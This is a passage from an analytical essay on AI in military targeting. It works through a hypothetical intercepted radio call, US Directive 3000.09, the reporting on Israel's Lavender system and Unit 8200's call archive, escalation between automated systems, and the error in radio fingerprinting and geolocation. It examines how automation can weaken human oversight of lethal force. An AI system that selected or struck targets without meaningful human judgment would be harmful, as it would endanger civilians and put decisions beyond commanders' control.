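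The most persuasive reason for speed is the danger to the patrol. A trained mortar crew can fire ten or more rounds in a minute, and soldiers on a bridge have almost nowhere to take cover. If the message was an order to fire, an officer who spends two minutes looking for a linguist may lose people whom a faster response would have saved. Anyone who insists on specific authorisation has to accept some deaths of this kind to spare villagers who would be killed without it.

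However, speed helps the patrol only if the fast action stops the shells. The crew has already heard "Send it now", so a strike on the speaker four minutes later cannot stop the first rounds. It might prevent the speaker from correcting the crew's aim, but jamming would do that within about a second, without destroying the house. A radar that tracks the shells in flight can also locate the mortar without relying on the translation. The danger to the patrol is therefore a good argument for automatic warning and jamming, but a weaker one for an automatic strike on the handset.

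American planners give speed more weight. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. In a new chapter, the Pentagon anticipates a move from systems in which a person initiates an action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The Pentagon also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but the chapter does not provide them.

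### Machines without fear

Speed and jamming are military reasons for autonomy, but Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued that autonomous weapons might also be better for civilians. His argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) starts from how soldiers behave. He cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians, by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect.

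Arkin thinks that many of soldiers' violations of the laws of war come from fear, anger and exhaustion, which a machine lacks. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car because waiting could get him killed, whereas a robot can wait because an army can replace it. Arkin also suggests that robots could combine more sources of information before they fire, and would be less likely than people under stress to fit new facts to what they already expect. He accepts that machines will make mistakes, but thinks they might eventually obey the laws of war more reliably than soldiers do. He has supported a moratorium until someone can show that machines meet that standard.

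The US government has made a related argument without mentioning emotions. In a 2018 white paper quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), it said that automated functions for identifying and engaging targets can let weapons strike "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". Tests could confirm or refute this claim for a particular weapon.

Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist and one of Arkin's most persistent critics, replied that robots had neither the sensors nor the reasoning to tell combatants from civilians, so their calm would be of little use. Models that can follow speech and video have since weakened part of that objection. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch objected that emotions also restrain people. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd or on an enemy who looks helpless, and a ruler who wanted to massacre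 civilians could do so more easily with weapons that cannot refuse.

The village example raises a problem separate from the two critics' objections. Arkin's best point is that a robot can hold its fire because only the robot is at risk. Here the patrol is at risk, so waiting endangers human lives whether a person or a machine makes the decision, and the pressure to strike early remains. Fear would not have caused the mistake either. If the software has misinterpreted a request for a van as an order for a mortar, a machine that follows the rules perfectly will still hit the house because it is applying them to false information.

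Arkin's argument supports using the same equipment differently, to gather better evidence before anyone decides on a strike. Because a drone without a crew doesn't need to protect itself, it can fly low over the trees to look, at the risk of being shot down, where an army might hesitate to send a helicopter.

### Directive 3000.09

The Congressional Research Service points out that the United States does not prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), governs them. It counts a weapon as autonomous even if a supervisor can stop it, so the village system would still be an autonomous weapon if a supervisor could veto its actions.

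The directive's central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service quotes an August 2018 government paper, which explains that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. The paper adds that this judgment does not require manual control of the weapon, but a person must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use it. A commander can do that in an order signed in advance.

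Human Rights Watch (2023) called that year's revision of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 version. The Arms Control Association noted that the directive still did not explain the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) stressed that the phrase had not changed. It had been central to the American position in talks at the United Nations, so any change would have been significant. The vagueness is useful in diplomacy, but the phrase settles little here, because an officer who wants to approve every strike and an officer who wants to leave the munition alone until dawn could both cite it.

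The senior review, held before formal development and again before fielding, is more precise. It expressly covers an autonomous weapon made by modifying an ordinary one, and linking the transcription software to the munition would be such a modification. Before development, officials must verify that the system's target selection takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they must verify that tests covered realistic conditions and possible enemy action, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that somebody will monitor changes in its surroundings and its data.

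Four kinds of system are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only what an operator has selected;
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they select only equipment as targets;
- supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment;
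- autonomous systems that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as some jammers.

A gun that shoots down rockets aimed at a base fits the second exemption. The village munition fits none of them, because a patrol on foot is neither a base nor a vehicle and the person speaking is not equipment. A newly developed American equivalent of the Harpy would also need the review, since it hunts for radars instead of defending anything nearby. Field commanders may not avoid the review by using an exempt weapon in a way its exemption doesn't cover.

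However, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", and an army whose patrols were dying under mortar fire would have a plausible case. The defence act for the 2026 fiscal year now requires that Congress be notified of any waiver. The directive also calls for developers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the mission still succeeds, but it gives no figure for what is acceptable.

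The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and also requires a review every year. CSIS dates the memorandum to 5 June, which means the deadline passed on 3 September. No public report shows that the department has issued the update, so the January 2023 text remains the latest available. A revision could have escaped public notice, but the law requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of Congress of any change within 30 days and explain it.

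The memorandum tells the armed forces to remove unnecessary barriers to AI, but it also requires that systems be reliable and controllable and that commanders stay accountable. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the directive as the centre of that debate and said it does not cover the use and testing of AI. That claim is too broad, because the directive has a section on testing weapons that incorporate AI. The gap is in AI that is not part of a weapon. CSIS therefore wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets and commands munitions, wherever it runs. This definition would clearly cover the program that reads the handset's message and launches the munition, but not a program that only nominates the house for an officer to approve, since a person intervenes before the attack.

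The Pentagon's other 2026 documents call for speed. Its January AI strategy, as quoted by KJZZ, announced an "'AI-first' warfighting force across all components". That slogan does not authorize any weapon, and the strategy does not specify how much the agents it promises for the kill chain may do before a person approves. In June the department announced a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting, which it said would keep human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision". A Pentagon official also told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The official was describing current practice, and the new doctrine describes how that practice may change.

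The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer at the end of September, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that an internal memo issued two months later set deadlines for establishing it. Oversight has not grown at the same pace. The directive requires weapons with AI to follow the department's principles for responsible AI, but in the survey by congressional auditors that KJZZ described, four of ten project officials said their requirements did not align with those principles. The division that teaches staff about the principles had filled three of its ten authorized posts. A commander who signs an order letting the system act until dawn relies on such offices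 to have checked it beforehand.

### What a strike reveals to the enemy

An attack based on an intercept can reveal that someone was listening. In April 1943 American codebreakers read a Japanese naval message with the itinerary for Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto's visit to bases near Bougainville on the 18th. Yamamoto commanded Japan's Combined Fleet, and he would be barely within range of American fighters. Admiral Chester Nimitz, commander of the US Pacific Fleet, asked his intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, whether Japan had anyone as good to replace Yamamoto. Layton thought it did not.

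Nimitz had to weigh that gain against the possible loss of the code, which was providing much of what his staff knew about the Japanese navy. Fighters that met an admiral's aircraft at the right minute, some 400 miles from their base, would not look like luck, so the Americans prepared a cover story in which Allied coastwatchers had seen Yamamoto board his plane. The fighters shot him down on 18 April, and the Japanese navy did not conclude that the enemy was reading its messages. The gamble succeeded, but Nimitz and his staff had considered beforehand what they might lose.

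Military staffs call this comparison intelligence gain and loss. Intelligence officers estimate what the source would still provide, how likely the attack is to expose it and how soon they could replace it. Operations officers estimate what the attack would achieve, and a commander decides. Written as a rule, an attack is worth making when

B > D + p × V

where B is the value of the attack, D is the value of what this particular emitter would have gone on to reveal, p is the chance that the attack exposes the method of listening, and V is the value of everything else that the method would have produced. Nobody can measure these quantities exactly, but the rule shows what an automatic system leaves out if it knows only B.

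Repetition makes the omission worse. Suppose each strike has a two per cent chance of exposing the source. An officer considering one strike may reasonably ignore so small a risk. But if a system makes 50 such strikes, the chance that at least one exposes the source is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent, if the risks are independent. They may well not be, because a machine that reacts the same way every time produces a pattern. Once the enemy notices that a drone arrives four minutes after certain words, it can stop using those words, or use them to send the drone somewhere else.

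Defenders of advance authorisation can fairly reply that, for much tactical radio, a strike on a handset reveals little if the system hits all the enemy's handsets alike, because every army assumes its transmitters can be located. Hitting only the people who call for fire and sparing those who chat about food reveals far more, because the survivors can work out that someone understood the words. A strike on a place that the speaker only mentioned, like the attack on Yamamoto, would reveal even more.

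A commander can also set limits that protect the source of the intelligence. He can make a restricted list of frequencies that intelligence officers want to keep monitoring, or allow a strike only where the enemy could think the information came from another source. British forces in the Mediterranean did the latter during the Second World War. Before attacking convoys they knew about from decrypted messages, they sent reconnaissance aircraft where the crews would see them. In the village, one drone flight with a camera before the strike would provide both corroboration and a cover story.

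Specific authorisation does not solve this problem by itself, because the officer who approves the strike on the house may not know about the secret source that her approval would endanger. A restricted list protects the source under either kind of authorisation, as long as somebody keeps the list up to date.

### Escalation before anyone knows

Limits on a system bind only the army that sets them, and the other side may have automatic systems too. Suppose the village lies just across a ceasefire line. The software misreads the request for a van, and the system jams the handset's frequency within a second. The jamming also disrupts the other army's communications on nearby frequencies. That army's software treats a sudden loss of communications along the ceasefire line as the start of an attack and fires at the jammer. The first army's radar tracks the shells, and a launcher authorised in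 advance to answer artillery fires back. Both armies have casualties within a few minutes, before either commander knows about the van, even though each system has stayed within its orders.

The chain began with jamming, which most critics of autonomous attacks would allow and which Directive 3000.09 may exempt from senior review. How mild or grave an action seems is therefore a poor guide to its risk in a crisis. The kind of human monitoring planned under the new American doctrine would also come late, because an officer watching the first system would see the jamming only after it had begun.

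The evidence that autonomous systems could cause unintended escalation is thin, since no such exchange between armies is publicly known. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, reported in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) that the speed of autonomous systems led to such escalation in a wargame they ran. One game among experts shows that this is plausible but can't show how likely it is. Paul Scharre, who worked on the Pentagon's 2012 directive, has compared the danger to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped to send American share prices down and up again within minutes. Regulators responded with rules that halt trading when prices move too fast, but no authority can impose a similar halt on two armies.

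Defenders of advance authorisation are right that people can also start a war over a misread signal. But people usually take longer, which leaves time for a second report to arrive or for one commander to telephone the other. That time matters more on a ceasefire line than in the middle of a full-scale war, when one more exchange of mortar fire changes little outside the village where it happens. The risk of escalation is therefore hardly a reason to withhold advance authorisation in a full-scale war, but it is a strong reason to do so on a ceasefire line, for jamming as well as for strikes.

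The order the commander signs at dusk limits the targets, the area and the hours, but not how many times the system may act. He could add that limit. If the system had to stop after one action and wait for a person, it could not carry on an exchange by itself, and the patrol would lose little protection unless a second observer took over from the first.

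## The case that the danger lies in the intelligence, whoever approves the strike

An officer who approves a single strike and a commander who approves a class of targets in advance both rely on the same list of suspects. To make that list, people choose whose calls to record, and software transcribes the calls and marks some of the callers as suspects. Some critics think most of the danger to civilians arises at this stage. If they are right, the choice between the two kinds of approval matters less than either side supposes.

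Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that the debate about AI and weapons has concentrated on the wrong uses. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, an American research institute critical of the technology industry, and Meredith Whittaker heads the encrypted messaging service Signal. They write that governments have worried about whether AI models could help somebody build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, while armies use AI for surveillance and finding targets, where its mistakes can already kill civilians. They describe personal data as the link between commercial life and target lists, because an army can decide whom to watch using data that companies collect to sell advertising.

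In the fictional kill chain by Airwars, an analyst sees such data on a man whom the software scores at seven out of ten. He has made six calls to members of the enemy army in two weeks, about 30 per cent of his Facebook connections belong to it, and street cameras have recorded him near one of its bases three times. All of that could also be true of a soldier's brother who lives near the base. When a drone later films people loading crates into trucks, the analyst concludes that the crates probably hold weapons. The drone footage is a separate source, but the analyst interprets it this way because he or she already believes that the man is a fighter.

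### From a phone call to a list

To train software to find fighters, an army supplies the records of people it already believes to be fighters. The program searches for features they share, then scores everyone else by how closely they match. Human Rights Watch (2024) identified the method behind one Israeli tool as "positive unlabeled learning". Only the known suspects are labeled, and nobody has confirmed that the rest of the population are civilians. Such methods usually assume that the known cases are typical of all cases. If an army has found its suspects mainly through their phones, a high score may only mean that someone uses a phone as they do.

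Yossi Sariel published a book under a pen name in 2021, while he commanded Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. His examples of useful features for identifying militants included belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. War makes civilians do the same things, because families flee, lose their phones, borrow others and join large groups to find out which roads are open. The features therefore become less informative during a war, when an army most wants to use them.

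Someone then sets a threshold, and everyone who scores above it goes on the target list. The threshold is a choice about how much doubt to accept, but commanders can also use it to control how many targets they have. If they demand a certain number each day, staff can meet the demand by lowering the threshold.

The village handset in the original example had no history. Suppose instead that the army has recorded every call in the district for two years. Software matches the voice to a man who has changed phones twice since spring and whose brother-in-law belongs to a militia, and it scores him at 81 out of 100. The officer reads "Send it now" below that number, and a mortar seems more likely than a van. The cousin who answers may also get a higher score, because a suspect has just called him.

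### Lavender

The most detailed account of such a system in use is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew news site Local Call. It draws on testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They said the system, Lavender, gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people as possible targets. In earlier wars, analysts had cross-checked the evidence against each person, which was feasible for a few dozen senior commanders. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided to treat all members of Hamas's military wing, regardless of rank, as targets, and the old procedure could not produce a list that long.

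About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that 90 per cent were right about the person's link to Hamas. The army then let officers act on the list without examining the underlying intelligence. One senior officer, whom +972 calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, checking only that the target was a man. If so, he could approve the bombing, subject to an estimate of civilian deaths. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home.

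One error in ten would put about 3,700 people on a list of 37,000 by mistake, but the sample is a poor guide to the real number. B. said the army attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, which would have brought in weaker matches. Another source said the training data included civil defence workers. If the people who checked the sample used an equally loose definition of a Hamas operative, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result. They also checked whether Lavender had the right man, but not whether he still had his phone. B. said the most common mistakes occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or somebody else, whom the army then bombed at home.

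The IDF, Israel's military, rejected this account in a reply to the Guardian. It said it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict who is one, and that the system in question was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It said that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful, and that commanders assess the expected civilian harm for each strike. It also denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

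Part of that denial is hard to reconcile with public remarks by the head of AI at Israel's Unit 8200. In February 2023 he described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which he said the military had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes that this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, adds that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

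The evidence about how officers used the scores is weaker because it comes from anonymous sources. Their accounts also don't fully agree. One officer said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two of the war, but others said the army approved automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks in. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by a British defence institute, concludes that nobody can fully test such claims unless the IDF gives access to its systems. So a scoring tool very probably existed, but the 20-second approvals are a serious allegation that the military disputes.

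### Unit 8200's archive of calls

Profiling a whole population requires an enormous amount of recorded communication. In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reported that Unit 8200 had turned to Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, because military servers alone could not hold everything it wanted to keep. Several Israeli sources said the unit aimed to store "a million calls an hour". The Guardian's report, as carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence. Israel had long intercepted Palestinian calls, but the new system let officers play back the conversations of far more people.

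Straight Arrow News' *‘A million calls an hour’* reported that Unit 8200's archive of recorded calls held over 200 million hours of audio by July 2025. One person would need almost 23,000 years to hear it all, so analysts need software to select the tiny part they listen to. Three Unit 8200 sources told the Guardian that the archive had helped to prepare airstrikes. Arab News' *Israel’s Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* (2025) described reports that the military used stored calls to blackmail people, detain them or justify killing them afterwards. Almost anyone's recorded calls will include something that sounds suspicious to an officer who has a reason to look for it.

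Unit 8200 has also used intercepted conversations to build a language model. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reports that the unit trained it on about 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly through surveillance. Existing models could handle formal Arabic but not spoken dialects, which rarely appear in writing online. Recorded calls provided examples of those dialects, even when they had no intelligence value. One source gave the example of a caller telling someone to come outside because he is waiting by the school. The villager's call about the van would be equally useful for training. The model was still in training in late 2024, and the investigation could not establish whether the army had put it to use.

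Smaller language models were already in use in the West Bank. Sources told +972 Magazine that these programs searched recorded communications for Palestinians who expressed anger at the occupation or used words that suggested "troublemaking". Officers who knew no Arabic could read the results in Hebrew and choose people to arrest. "Sometimes it's just a division commander who wants 100 arrests per month," one source said. A vague suspicion was often enough for administrative detention, a renewable six-month prison term without charge or trial. The IDF replied only that professionals use such tools in a "rigorous process" to make intelligence as accurate as possible.

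Accuracy would not solve this problem. The Israeli sources themselves thought the number of arrests mattered more in the West Bank than the models' mistakes. A man can spend six months in prison for an angry remark that a program transcribed perfectly. Storing a recording, seemingly the mildest thing an army could do with an intercept, led to serious harm here without any weapon, so a rule about who approves strikes would not have helped him.

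### Why approval would settle so little

The argument against relying on approval starts from the fact that the approving officer can reject a name on the list only after other people have decided whose calls to collect, which suspects to use as examples and how high to set the threshold. Still, if she rejected every doubtful entry, even a very bad list would do little harm.

The critics therefore also need to show that she cannot tell which entries are doubtful. They can point out that the evidence for an entry often comes from the same data as the entry. If she asks why the man in the village is a suspect, the system shows her his brother-in-law and his changes of phone, the same facts that produced his score. This tells her how the system reached its result but gives her nothing that could prove it wrong.

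An army can avoid this by giving the person who approves the strike evidence from outside the system. The IDF says its analysts must make this kind of independent check, but +972's sources say the army dropped the requirement for junior targets. Their dispute is about whether the critics' argument applies to Israel.

Long lists make independent checks harder. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, but spending an hour on each would take almost 18 years of forty-hour weeks. An army could employ more analysts, but Sariel recommended AI in his book because people were a "bottleneck" in producing and approving targets. Although nobody had designed it as a safeguard, that bottleneck also limited how many people an army could wrongly mark for death.

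The critics are right that adding a signature to such a process would change little. But even in their main example, faulty intelligence explains only part of the harm. +972 Magazine's sources said that the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant and often attacked men at home at night. Suppose, with invented figures, that the army bombs 100 houses, each containing one target and five civilians, and that ten of the targets are civilians mistaken for militants. The strikes kill 510 civilians. A perfect target list would have saved 60 of them, but the other 450 die beside a correctly identified militant.

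Commanders chose to accept those 450 deaths, and they could have chosen otherwise without changing the software. The officers said that automated systems could easily link people to their family homes, which explains why attacking homes was convenient. Even if surveillance encouraged the choice, the people who set the policy remain responsible for it.

### Lists that people made

Defenders of AI can reply that human analysts also choose the wrong targets. In May 1999 an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. CIA officers had meant to target a Yugoslav arms agency but had put it in the wrong place on the map. The databases meant to prevent such mistakes still listed the embassy's old address. No AI was involved, and several people had a chance to object. Mass surveillance also predates language models. More than a decade ago, former members of Unit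 8200 said that they had monitored Palestinians with no links to militants, looking for secrets that could be used to blackmail them, such as debts, illnesses or sexual orientation.

The Belgrade case shows that people make such mistakes, but it also supports the critics' main claim, because the reviewers relied on data that contained the same error. AI increases the scale of these mistakes, since a team that can research 30 people a month may get several of them wrong but cannot mark 37,000 people.

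B. defended Lavender differently, telling +972 Magazine that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is close to Arkin's argument for machines without fear or anger. But B. added that the machine "did it coldly" and that this "made it easier". Such a program may prevent a soldier from killing in revenge, but it may also make killing easier for people who would otherwise have hesitated.

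The strongest reply is that software could search for signs of civilians as thoroughly as it searches for suspects. The archive that connects the man in the village to a militia might also contain his call that afternoon asking his cousin to bring the van after dark. An analyst with 200 other names to check would miss the call, but a program could find it in seconds. That evidence would be gone if the army had deleted its recordings to protect the villagers' privacy.

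One Israeli tool divided Gaza into 620 blocks and used the locations of more than a million phones to estimate how many residents had left each one. Officers told journalists that the tool helped them decide what they could do in an area and which weapons to use. Human Rights Watch objected that phone masts give only a rough location and that Gaza had lost most of its electricity. Families whose phones had run out of power could be left out of the estimate, and commanders might then bomb a block they wrongly believed was empty.

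According to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), the military also said that Gospel, which proposes buildings to attack, reduced civilian casualties, but critics called the system unproven. RUSI accepts that AI could improve targeting, but finds that the evidence from Gaza points more to gains in speed than in accuracy. Software can look for reasons to spare people, but only if commanders ask it to. The officers in +972's account described pressure to find more targets and none to remove names.

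### Limits on collection and inference

If the critics are right, rules about weapons leave much of the danger unregulated. Stop Killer Robots' *Use of Lavender data processing system in Gaza* acknowledges that Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because a person makes and carries out the decision to strike. A treaty that banned only autonomous weapons would not cover Lavender.

Limits on collection could start with the right to privacy. Human Rights Watch cites the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, under which a state's interference with privacy must be necessary and proportionate, even for foreigners abroad. The group accepts that the law of war changes what counts as unlawful interference once fighting begins. An army that listens to radios around a bridge its patrol is crossing therefore has a much better case than one that stores every call in the district for years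 in case some prove useful.

Khlaaf and colleagues want governments to restrict the collection of personal data and its transfer for intelligence purposes. They would extend the restrictions to AI models trained on such data, because attackers can sometimes extract training data from a model's answers. They also want armies to be able to trace the data and labour behind any military AI system, and suggest that it may be necessary to keep commercial models out of military systems altogether.

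Khlaaf and colleagues worry mainly that an adversary could use commercial models against a country's own citizens, so their proposals only partly fit the Israeli case. OpenAI refused Unit 8200 direct access to its model, and the unit built its own from intercepted calls. Khlaaf and colleagues concede that a purely military model would still make mistakes and could leak its data.

Suppliers can impose limits too, but only on what they supply. Microsoft (2025) opened a formal review after the Guardian's report and said its terms prohibit storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians. The National (2025) reported that the review "found evidence that supports elements" of the Guardian's reporting. Smith (2025) then told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. According to SecurityWeek,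 an Israeli security official said this did "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. Microsoft would not say how it would stop the military from moving the work to one of the hundreds of other Azure subscriptions the military holds.

Limits on inference would apply even to data that an army may lawfully keep. An army could treat a score as a reason to investigate someone, but never as evidence that he is a fighter. It could also forbid staff to lower the threshold because they have run out of targets, and stop judging them by how many targets they list. In the village, the officer would then see the recording and the location without the number 81, and have to find out for herself whether the man was calling for a mortar or a van.

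Some soldiers would die because of these limits. The deleted calls might have included one in which a real observer agreed to direct mortar fire at the bridge, and a warning based on that call could have kept the patrol away. The case for limits is stronger when an army records everyone in advance than when it listens to a known enemy unit during a battle.

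## Whether a radio emission shows who is at its source

An army that kept no archive of calls and ignored every score would still have the eleven seconds from the village. Suppose that the translation is perfect as well. Before anyone can treat the speaker as a target, someone has to draw four inferences from the signal:

1. It came from a particular device, such as the handset that an enemy observer used yesterday.
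2. The device is in a particular place.
3. A particular person is holding it.
4. That person is a lawful target.

Claims about the device, its position and the speaker are separate, and any of them can be false while the rest are true. Better receivers mostly help identify and locate the device, because its physical properties and position leave traces in the signal. A recorded voice may help identify the speaker, but the radio wave is the same whether a soldier or a farmer is transmitting.

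### Recognising the device

Many devices transmit an identifier. A mobile phone has one number for its SIM card and another for the handset, and anyone can move a SIM card to a different handset in a minute. A simple two-way radio may send no identifier at all. Engineers therefore try to recognise transmitters by their flaws, a method called radio fingerprinting. Small differences between components make two radios of the same model transmit slightly differently, so one may be a little further off its nominal frequency than the other. A neural network can learn such differences from recordings of each radio.

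But the signal also changes on its way to the receiver, as walls and hills reflect it, and the network may learn the path instead of the radio. *Exposing the Fingerprint* (Al-Shawabka et al., 2020) measured this effect using 20 radios with identical circuits. The network identified the right radio 85 per cent of the time when the path stayed the same, but only 9 per cent of the time when it changed between training and testing. Guessing would have scored 5 per cent. On a larger set of recordings from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, accuracy fell from 30 to 17 per cent. Correcting the recordings for distortion recovered part of the loss. *LoRa Device Fingerprinting in the Wild* (Elmaghbub and Hamdaoui, 2021) tested networks on 25 low-power transmitters and found that they did well under the conditions they had trained in, but poorly when the day, the place or the radio's settings changed.

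Both teams tested civilian equipment. Armies may get better results, but they seldom publish their tests. Even so, a match between the village handset and the one an observer used yesterday is weak evidence that they are the same handset unless someone has tested the software on handsets that moved after it was trained on their signals.

### Finding the position

When direction finders locate a handset by crossing their bearings, the sideways error of each bearing grows with distance:

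sideways error = distance × tan(bearing error)

An error of 2 degrees misplaces a handset 20 kilometres away by about 700 metres. At 2 kilometres the same error is only 70 metres, roughly the radius of the circle in the village, so a drone with this receiver would have to fly within about 2 kilometres of the handset to draw a circle that small.

The location is also less precise when the lines cross at a narrow angle. If both receivers are 20 kilometres away and each bearing is accurate to within 2 degrees, lines that cross at right angles place the handset in a square with sides of about 1.4 kilometres. Lines that cross at only 20 degrees place it in a thin diamond roughly eight kilometres long. Taking more bearings averages out random errors, but not an error they all share, such as one from a badly aligned compass.

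Receivers can also compare arrival times. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so if one receiver picks up a transmission a microsecond before another, the handset is 300 metres nearer to the first. The points that fit this difference form a curve called a hyperbola, and a third receiver supplies another curve that crosses it. The receivers' clocks have to agree very closely, because a disagreement of a tenth of a microsecond changes the measured difference by 30 metres. If the receivers are five kilometres apart and the handset is 20 kilometres in front of them, that moves the estimate about 120 metres sideways. Echoes can cause errors in both methods. If a hill blocks the direct path, the bearing points to whatever reflected the signal, and the longer route delays its arrival.

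An officer who sees a circle on a map also needs to know how often the handset is inside it. Some systems draw a circle that should contain the emitter 50 per cent of the time, and others draw one that should contain it 95 per cent of the time. If errors are equally likely in every direction and follow a bell curve, the 95 per cent circle is about twice as wide. If the village circle, 150 metres across, is a 50 per cent circle, the 95 per cent circle would be more than 300 metres across and cover about four times the area. A commander could forbid any strike if a house lies inside the 95 per cent circle, and software would apply that rule more consistently than a tired officer. There is a good case for advance authorisation of this one step, provided that the system estimates its own error accurately.

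### Satellite phones in Iraq

In 2003 American intelligence had a seemingly easier way to locate Iraq's leaders. Some of them used Thuraya satellite phones, which contain a GPS chip, so analysts could get the phone's coordinates from an intercept. Human Rights Watch investigated the resulting strikes in *Off Target* (2003), and the ICRC's casebook reprints extracts from the report's chapter *II. Conduct of the air war*. According to the manufacturer, the coordinates were accurate only to within 100 metres. A circle with that radius covers about three hectares, more than four football pitches.

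On 7 April 2003 a bomber dropped four 2,000-pound bombs on a house in the al-Mansur district of Baghdad, reportedly because an intercepted call had placed Saddam Hussein there. The bombs killed an estimated 18 civilians but not Saddam. Half of such bombs land within 13 metres of their target, but the call could be located only to within about 100 metres. The area where the caller could have been was therefore almost 60 times as large as the circle that half the bombs would hit. A more accurate bomb could not have made up for that. When a location is this imprecise, a commander can improve the odds of killing the caller only by destroying more of the neighbourhood.

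Human Rights Watch's *Hundreds of Civilian Deaths in Iraq Were Preventable* (2003) counted 50 strikes on senior leaders, which killed dozens of civilians but none of the leaders. Location error can hardly explain every failure. The bombs also wrecked neighbouring houses, so a few strikes should have succeeded by luck if the leaders had been within 100 metres of the target coordinates. Many of them were probably somewhere else. In Basra, on 5 April, an attack meant for General Ali Hassan al-Majid killed 17 civilians, and perfect coordinates would have led to the same house being hit. The families next door had never seen him in the area, and coalition forces captured him alive in August.

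Human Rights Watch could not determine how American commanders linked a phone to its user. It thought they might have compared voices with a database, but pointed out that they were tracking phones, not individuals. Its investigators had good evidence of who died but much weaker evidence of the secret intelligence behind each strike. The Los Angeles Times' *Report Notes Toll of Cluster Bombs, Strikes in Iraq* says the Pentagon "often" used the phones' signals to find these targets, though the Pentagon said other sources supported them. A Pentagon official who had not read the report told VOA that killing leaders can shorten a war and that the United States regretted civilian deaths.

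The attackers also learned little from each strike. Major General Stanley McChrystal, then a senior officer on the Joint Staff, said that after the al-Mansur strike the military had "essentially a hole in the ground" and no firm assessment of who had been there. The strikes on leaders continued throughout the main fighting. An army that cannot tell whom it has killed cannot work out how often its phone evidence is wrong. An automatic system that learned from the results of its strikes would have the same problem.

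### One SIM card in Takhar

On 2 September 2010 an American airstrike hit a convoy in Takhar, a province in northern Afghanistan. ISAF, the NATO-led force, announced that it had struck Muhammad Amin, the Taliban's shadow deputy governor of the province. In *The Takhar attack*, a report for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, Clark (2011) concluded that the strike had killed a different man, Zabet Amanullah. Amanullah, a former Taliban commander, had laid down his arms in 2001 and was campaigning for a relative in a parliamentary election. Clark interviewed survivors, police, Afghan officials and senior officers of the Special Forces unit that carried out the attack.

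emptywheel's *Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence* (2011), a blog post that quotes the report at length, sets out how the unit chose its target. A detainee's information led the unit to Amin, who was his relative. By monitoring mobile phones, analysts mapped the people around Amin, including someone in Kabul whom he called. They came to believe that the SIM card from that Kabul number had been passed to Amin, and that he had begun to call himself Zabet Amanullah. The real Amanullah was using his own phone under his own name, but the analysts treated his name as an alias and never looked into his life.

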